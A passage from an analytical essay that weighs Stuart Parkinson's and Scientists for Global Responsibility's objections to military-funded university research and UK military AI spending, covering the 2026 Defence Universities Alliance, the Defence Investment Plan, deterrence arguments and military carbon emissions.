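
In 2022 Parkinson urged scientists and engineers to take "a personal stand" by refusing any military-funded work, and he wanted scientific organisations to support them. The following year he asked whether there should be a presumption against military funding of academic research, with exceptions only under "specific public benefit criteria". He did not specify the criteria. Research on treating wounds would presumably qualify, but navigation software for robots would be harder to judge.

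The Ministry of Defence argues that it needs to work with universities. In its 2022 AI strategy, it wrote that its ability to use AI "is rooted in the vitality of our industrial and academic AI base". The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote in the foreword that Britain must not cede a vital advantage to its adversaries. On this view, a scientist who refuses military work does not remove the threat and leaves the country less able to meet it.

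A related objection is that refusal leaves the work to others, who may have fewer scruples. This is less convincing when skilled people are scarce. According to the briefing reproduced by WiredGov, shortages of scientists and engineers already make it hard to recruit for defence research, especially for jobs that need a high security clearance, so a lot of refusals would slow some projects. But if refusal works, Parkinson has to answer Wallace's objection that it would weaken Britain but not its rivals. A scientist may also refuse simply because they think the work is wrong, and that reason holds even if somebody else would do it.

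The presumption also has a practical weakness, because it depends on who funds the research. Most of the projects on the campaign's list had received money from the civilian research councils or other parts of UKRI. A university could refuse all MOD funding and still produce software that an arms company later puts in a weapon. The campaign's proposals, which include risk assessments and contract clauses against harmful uses, address this problem more directly.

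UKRI also opposes such rules in principle. It supports researchers' right to choose whether to do defence work and holds that neither choice should be "penalised or prevented by institutional policy or actions". A university-wide presumption against military funding would conflict with this position by stopping willing researchers from taking the money, though individuals could still refuse it.

### The Defence Universities Alliance

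The government has since moved towards closer military ties with universities. The defence minister Luke Pollard launched the Defence Universities Alliance, a formal partnership between the MOD and 35 universities, at the University of Manchester on 13 July 2026. Almost 100 institutions had applied. The full list, in the Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026), includes nine of the 12 universities in the campaign's count, but not Cambridge, Imperial College or Southampton.

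The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) commits members to expanding their defence research, publicising it and raising awareness of "the importance of supporting Defence and National Security outcomes". They must let arms companies and the armed forces attend careers events, though careers guidance must stay balanced and impartial. In return, the MOD offers them better access to ministers and a chance to influence its research plans, but the charter contains no promise of research money.

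In 2022 Parkinson argued that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) wanted most of British science within its influence, but he had only a list of technologies to support this. In the charter, the MOD writes that it is working with UKRI and the science department "to ensure UKRI funding provides greater support to Defence aims and objectives". This does not go as far as Parkinson's claim, but it shows the ministry trying to influence how a civilian funder spends its money.

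Members of the Defence Universities Alliance take a more favourable view. The University of Manchester (2026) expects new opportunities for researchers and students in AI, robotics and other fields, and says it will maintain its commitment to academic freedom. Meghan Udale, a doctoral researcher, takes a middle position in *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. She thinks better coordination could strengthen research, but she wants a transparent ethical review process and warns that large contractors could end up owning the results of publicly funded work.

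Before the launch, the campaign group Demilitarise Education demanded in *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance as a Threat to Academic Freedom* (2026) that universities consult staff and students and disclose their discussions about joining the alliance. Ten organisations endorsed the statement. SGR is not listed among them, but its recent work on universities makes a similar case.

In *Disciplining dissent* (2025), Laura Shewan, an SGR campaigner, argues that universities short of money find it hard to turn down arms companies, which offer them income and their students jobs. She asserts that arms funding breaches universities' duty to provide a public benefit, but cites no legal authority. She has better evidence on protest, citing press reports, based on emails released under freedom of information law, that Glasgow, Loughborough and Heriot-Watt universities agreed to monitor students'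 social media for signs of protest against arms companies at careers fairs. Glasgow and Loughborough are now founding members of the alliance.

Shewan's point about money also applies to UKRI's principle of free choice. Researchers at a member university may still refuse defence work, but if more of UKRI's own funding goes to defence, they will have fewer non-defence grants to apply for.

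## The objection to military spending and the proposed alternative

Parkinson's complaint about research grants is part of a broader objection to how Britain spends money on security, and he had worked out most of it before AI mattered much to the armed forces. In 2013 he and two co-authors wrote *Offensive Insecurity*, an SGR report on the role of science and technology in British security strategy. As Parkinson summarised it eight years later, they found that government research spending favoured military answers to security problems over work on the causes of conflict. They also found that military research favoured "force projection", meaning equipment for operating far from Britain, over equipment for defending British territory.

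He thought the Integrated Review of 2021 made this worse. The navy was to keep an aircraft carrier group "permanently available" and send it regularly to the seas around China and India. The air force was getting long-range strike planes and more armed drones with "global reach", and the target for the nuclear stockpile rose from 180 warheads to 260. The plans involved AI mainly in the future combat aircraft, which the government wanted to be able to "defeat any adversary in air-to-air combat".

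AI is hard to divide into offensive and defensive kinds, because similar recognition software can guide a strike drone or find a sea mine. The UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), its programme for the armed forces over the next four years, funds autonomous minehunting, AI to sort underwater surveillance data, and autonomous jets that could fly from aircraft carriers. By the standard of *Offensive Insecurity*, the jets are much more objectionable than the minehunters, but Parkinson has not classified military AI projects in this way.

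### Human security

In its 2020 submission to the Integrated Review, SGR complained that the government had never clearly defined "national security". It wanted ministers to adopt human security, an approach championed by the United Nations that starts from the wellbeing of individuals. Parkinson describes it in terms of three freedoms:

- freedom from fear, which includes protection from violence and environmental crises;
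- freedom from want, which includes decent food, healthcare and housing;
- freedom from indignity, which includes freedom from human rights abuses.

A government that took this approach would have to compare a drone programme with hospitals or flood defences as ways of keeping people safe. Parkinson expects that it would then spend more on health, welfare and the environment. But the right size for the armed forces would still depend on which threats the government thought most serious, since the first of the three freedoms includes protection from violence and an invading army would threaten all three.

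In 2020 SGR listed seven priorities: accidental nuclear war, climate change, other damage to the natural environment, pandemics, inequality and poverty, regional wars fuelled by the arms trade, and arms races in new technologies such as AI and robotics. It blamed the arms races on a lack of strong international controls. The list, which predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by seventeen months, does not include a deliberate attack by another state on Britain or an ally.

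### The 2021 spending figures

In May 2021, Parkinson calculated that the government planned to spend an average of £47bn a year on the military between 2021 and 2025, but only about £6bn a year on cutting the UK's carbon emissions. The government was adding £24bn to the military budget over four years while cutting overseas aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income. He cited a Center for Global Development estimate that aid in 2021 would be £4.5bn lower than in 2019, a cut of 30%. The center's researchers also thought cuts to immunisation could lead to as many as 100,000 extra deaths.

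The comparison with climate spending exaggerates the difference in national effort, because the state pays for the armed forces, while households and companies pay for much of the work of cutting emissions. The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, recommended at least £40bn a year from the rest of the economy and £9bn to £12bn from the government. The government planned to spend between half and two-thirds of its recommended share. This shortfall is a better argument for Parkinson than the size of the military budget, because it would be a failing however much the government spent on defence.

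Parkinson also explained that the £24bn would buy less new equipment than it appeared to. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had found a shortfall of about £8.3bn in the military equipment budget up to 2025. Another £7.5bn of the increase was an old election promise that the auditors had already counted. Together these come to nearly £16bn, so he expected at least two-thirds of the increase to go on existing plans.

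None of these figures covers AI alone. The closest are the £2bn for the combat aircraft and an extra £375m a year for research on new military technologies, which also covered space, quantum technology, lasers and fast missiles. The figures therefore support a general objection to the government's priorities, but they can't show how much AI was costing the climate or aid budgets.

### The jobs comparison

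Parkinson also argues that moving the money would create more jobs. The government expected the extra £24bn for the military to create 40,000 jobs over four years, or about 1,700 per £1bn. It expected its ten-point climate plan to create over 90,000. SGR thought the government was really giving that plan no more than £11bn, which works out at about 8,200 jobs per £1bn, nearly five times the military figure.

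The gap may be much smaller in practice. If private companies were also investing in the same climate projects, public money did not create all those jobs, and about £43bn of private investment would eliminate the difference. Both figures are also official forecasts that leave out how long the jobs would last, what they would pay and whether the workers would otherwise have been unemployed. Climate schemes can also fail. Parkinson noted that the government spent only 13% of a planned £1.5bn on home insulation grants in 2020–21 and then closed the scheme.

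Parkinson accepted that "a more rigorous economic assessment" was needed, but said earlier academic work had found that military spending creates significantly fewer jobs than most alternatives. He cited only one study for this, a 2011 study of the United States.

The Royal Society (2015), Britain's academy of sciences, described the benefits of defence work in a submission to an earlier defence review. The defence industry then employed 162,400 people directly, more than a fifth of them in research and development. The academy added that people trained in government security research can be valuable elsewhere, citing Ripjar, a data company founded by engineers from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Defence research clearly has economic benefits, but the academy's figures do not show whether the same money would have done more in another field.

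The government now expects its defence investments to support nearly 60,000 more jobs in 2029–30 than in 2023–24, 33,000 of them direct. It published this estimate before it published the method used to produce it.

### What Parkinson and SGR would do instead

Besides its demands on autonomous weapons, SGR asked the government in 2020 to cut military funding rapidly, beginning with the technologies with the greatest "offensive" capability. The money would go to climate change, poverty, and other health, social and environmental problems. An "arms conversion" programme would retrain arms industry workers and move them into green jobs. SGR did not say how large the cuts should be, how long they should take or what the retraining would cost.

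Conversion to civilian work may be easier for AI than for most of the arms industry. Somebody who writes software to coordinate drones could probably use the same skills to manage an electricity grid, whereas a nuclear submarine yard has no obvious civilian product. The overlap between civilian and military research, which Parkinson usually treats as a problem, would make the change easier.

In *Artificial intelligence*, Simms and Parkinson (2018) made the proposal that deals most directly with AI budgets. They wanted 20% of all AI research and development money, civilian and military, to be spent on assessing the likely benefits and harms of new systems and suggesting ways to prevent the harms. They argued that regulators could not do their job without this. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2019) repeated the idea in its journal, calling it better than "merely crossing our fingers".

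They did not explain why the share should be 20%, or whether it should apply to each project, each company or the country as a whole. Under the 2026 plan, the MOD will spend £300m over four years on projects it lists specifically as AI. A fifth of that would be £60m, although not all of the £300m is for research. The MOD's ethical principles already require staff to look for unintended harms, so the proposal would set a fixed budget for work the MOD has agreed to do. But if the MOD ran the assessments, it would still be judging its own projects.

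### Deterrence after the invasion of Ukraine

The government's main argument for higher spending is deterrence, the idea that a country able to defeat an attack is less likely to suffer one. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said in the UK Government's *PM speech announcing the Defence Investment Plan* (2026), "The best way to defend is to deter." The 2025 Strategic Defence Review had argued that Britain must be ready to fight and win a long, intense war in order to prevent one. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), the review also warned that European countries must do more because their security is no longer the United States' main international concern. On this view, weapons that can reach an enemy's territory help to keep the peace.

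Parkinson (2023), in *Eight reasons why UK military spending shouldn't be increased*, answered this argument a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2021, he wrote, NATO countries spent 17 times as much on their armed forces as Russia and four times as much as China, and Britain alone spent more than Russia. NATO had five times as many strike and fighter planes as Russia and nearly three times as many tanks. Russia then lost almost 1,800 tanks in the first year of the war, more than half its fleet. British military aid to Ukraine that year cost £2.3bn, about 5% of the military budget, so he did not think supporting Ukraine required a general increase.

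These are good answers to the claim that Russia outguns NATO, but they are less reassuring if the United States, which pays for a large part of NATO's strength, might not come to Europe's aid. Parkinson's figures for Russian losses are also more than three years old. The British government now cites a NATO warning that Russia could be ready to attack the alliance by the end of the decade.

Budgets are also a poor guide to whether forces are ready to fight. In June 2026 Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, told a Lords committee that he was most worried about day-to-day funding for exercises and operations. Parkinson made a related complaint in 2023, calling the carrier group "extravagant" at a time when generals were short of ammunition. He and the generals see similar problems here, and disagree mainly about whether more money would solve them.

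Parkinson (2026) recommended "non-offensive defence" in *The global surge in military spending and military carbon emissions*, a talk to climate campaigners in Aberdeen that July. Under this approach, a country protects its own territory but avoids weapons that threaten anyone else's. He combined it with "common security", under which states take one another's security concerns into account and settle disputes through diplomacy and bodies such as the UN. Non-offensive defence would allow air defences and minehunting drones, including those that use AI, so it is a better reply to the deterrence argument than a general call for cuts.

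The idea is hard to apply to Britain, however, because Britain has promised to defend its NATO allies. British troops protecting Estonia from invasion would be fighting defensively but far from home. They would need ships, aircraft and perhaps missiles able to hit bases inside Russia, and most of that equipment would count as force projection. Parkinson covered the idea on a single slide and did not explain what it would mean for an alliance member.

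### Rivals who carry on regardless

Ben Wallace objected that scientists who refuse military work would weaken Britain but not its rivals. The objection applies equally to cutting military AI. Parkinson's 2023 article is about budgets, tanks and ships, and he does not appear to have answered this objection in print.

The 2018 briefing comes closest to an answer. In it, Simms and Parkinson argue that a lead in military technology rarely brings the quick victory its supporters expect. Before the First World War, strategists thought that railways and fast-firing artillery would make wars short. In the Second World War, heavy bombing of cities did not force a rapid surrender. Other countries also eventually acquire new weapons, and small armed drones are cheap enough to spread widely, including to non-state groups. The briefing suggests that the United States backed the treaty against chemical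 weapons partly because it decided that a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction" was more useful to its enemies than to itself.

Because this argument relies on self-interest, a government could accept it without trusting Russia or China. But it supports an agreement that binds every country, while SGR's demand for cuts does not depend on other countries making them too. Such an agreement looks distant after Russia and the United States blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update could change which of a drone's decisions are automated without changing anything an inspector could see.

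### Spending since 2025

British policy has moved further from what Parkinson wants. When the government published the Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, it promised more than £4bn for autonomous systems, including over £2bn of new money, according to its *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The reviewers called a shift towards autonomy and AI an "immediate priority". A year later, the investment plan raised the sum to over £5bn, out of £298bn for defence over four years.

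The UK Government also listed some of its AI spending separately in the plan:

| Project | Purpose | Four-year budget |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | getting AI to the armed forces quickly, including AI-enabled swarms | £100m |
| Project FRONTIER and related work | AI to support decisions across defence | £100m |
| Land AI C2 | software to help army commanders decide faster | £80m |
| AI for underwater dominance | handling data from underwater surveillance | £20m |

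The £300m total is about 0.1% of the plan. Actual AI spending is higher, because AI is also built into much larger programmes, such as a £1.8bn network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The government has not given an overall figure.

Cost gives Parkinson only a limited argument against military AI. Cancelling everything in the table would save £75m a year, and cancelling all the autonomous systems would save about £1.25bn. Parkinson puts the total cut in British aid at more than £13bn a year from 2027, when aid is due to fall to 0.3% of national income. The nuclear programme alone will receive over £20bn more in these four years than in the previous four. Cuts to submarines and warheads could therefore release far more money for aid and the climate than cuts to software, and the case against military AI has to rest mainly on what it might do in war.

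Ministers argue that AI makes military capabilities cheaper. That could allow a smaller budget, but they want to use AI to make the army more lethal while the budget grows. They have also promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with policy frameworks on using AI responsibly.

In 2023 Parkinson wanted the government to reverse its military "tilt" towards Asia, and this has partly happened. The 2025 reviewers recommended a "NATO first" policy that concentrates on Europe and the North Atlantic. The government accepted the recommendation, but it still wants to keep a military presence in the Indo-Pacific.

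In Parliament the pressure is mostly for more spending. John Healey resigned as defence secretary on 11 June 2026 because he thought the draft investment plan fell "well short" of what was needed, the House of Lords Library reports. The government then published a plan without identifying where £4.7bn of the funding would come from. By October Healey was finance minister and said "reprioritization" in other departments would fill the gap (Defense News, *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'*, 2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a path to spending 3% of national income on defence by 2030 (Lloyd, *Budget will outline path to meet defence spending pledge by 2030*, 2026).

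Healey, a minister, has now said that money for military spending will come from other departments. This is better evidence for Parkinson's claim that military spending displaces other spending than anything Parkinson had in 2021, when he had to infer a transfer from some budgets rising while others fell.

### Military carbon emissions

Since 2025 Parkinson has written mostly about a different objection to military spending, its greenhouse gas emissions. *Military spending surge is critical threat to climate* (Parkinson, 2025) summarises his review of 11 recent studies. He concluded that each extra $100bn of military spending adds about 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the annual military footprint, which includes the supply chain but not the effects of war itself. If NATO members meet their new spending target of 3.5% of national income, he expects their emissions to rise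 by about 132 million tonnes a year, more than Chile emits.

The evidence for the central figure is thin because armed forces report only a small part of their emissions. In the Aberdeen talk, Parkinson gave a range of 4 to 59 million tonnes. By his figures, British military spending will be about £13bn a year higher in 2029–30 than in 2024–25. At the central rate, that increase would add between five and six million tonnes a year, but the true amount could be anywhere from under one million to around ten million. The effect also depends on how the money is spent, because extra fuel for jets and higher pay for soldiers produce very different amounts of emissions.

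In the same talk, Parkinson touched on armed forces' hope that drones, robots and AI will help to reduce their emissions. A small drone does burn far less fuel than a fighter jet, but he rated the chance of success by the 2040s as "limited/negative". Many drones fail, AI needs more data centres, and cheaper flights may lead armed forces to fly more often. He also listed human rights among the obstacles, although they are a reason to object to drones and do not affect how much carbon drones save. SGR is still researching these technologies, and Parkinson gave no figure for the emissions from military AI.
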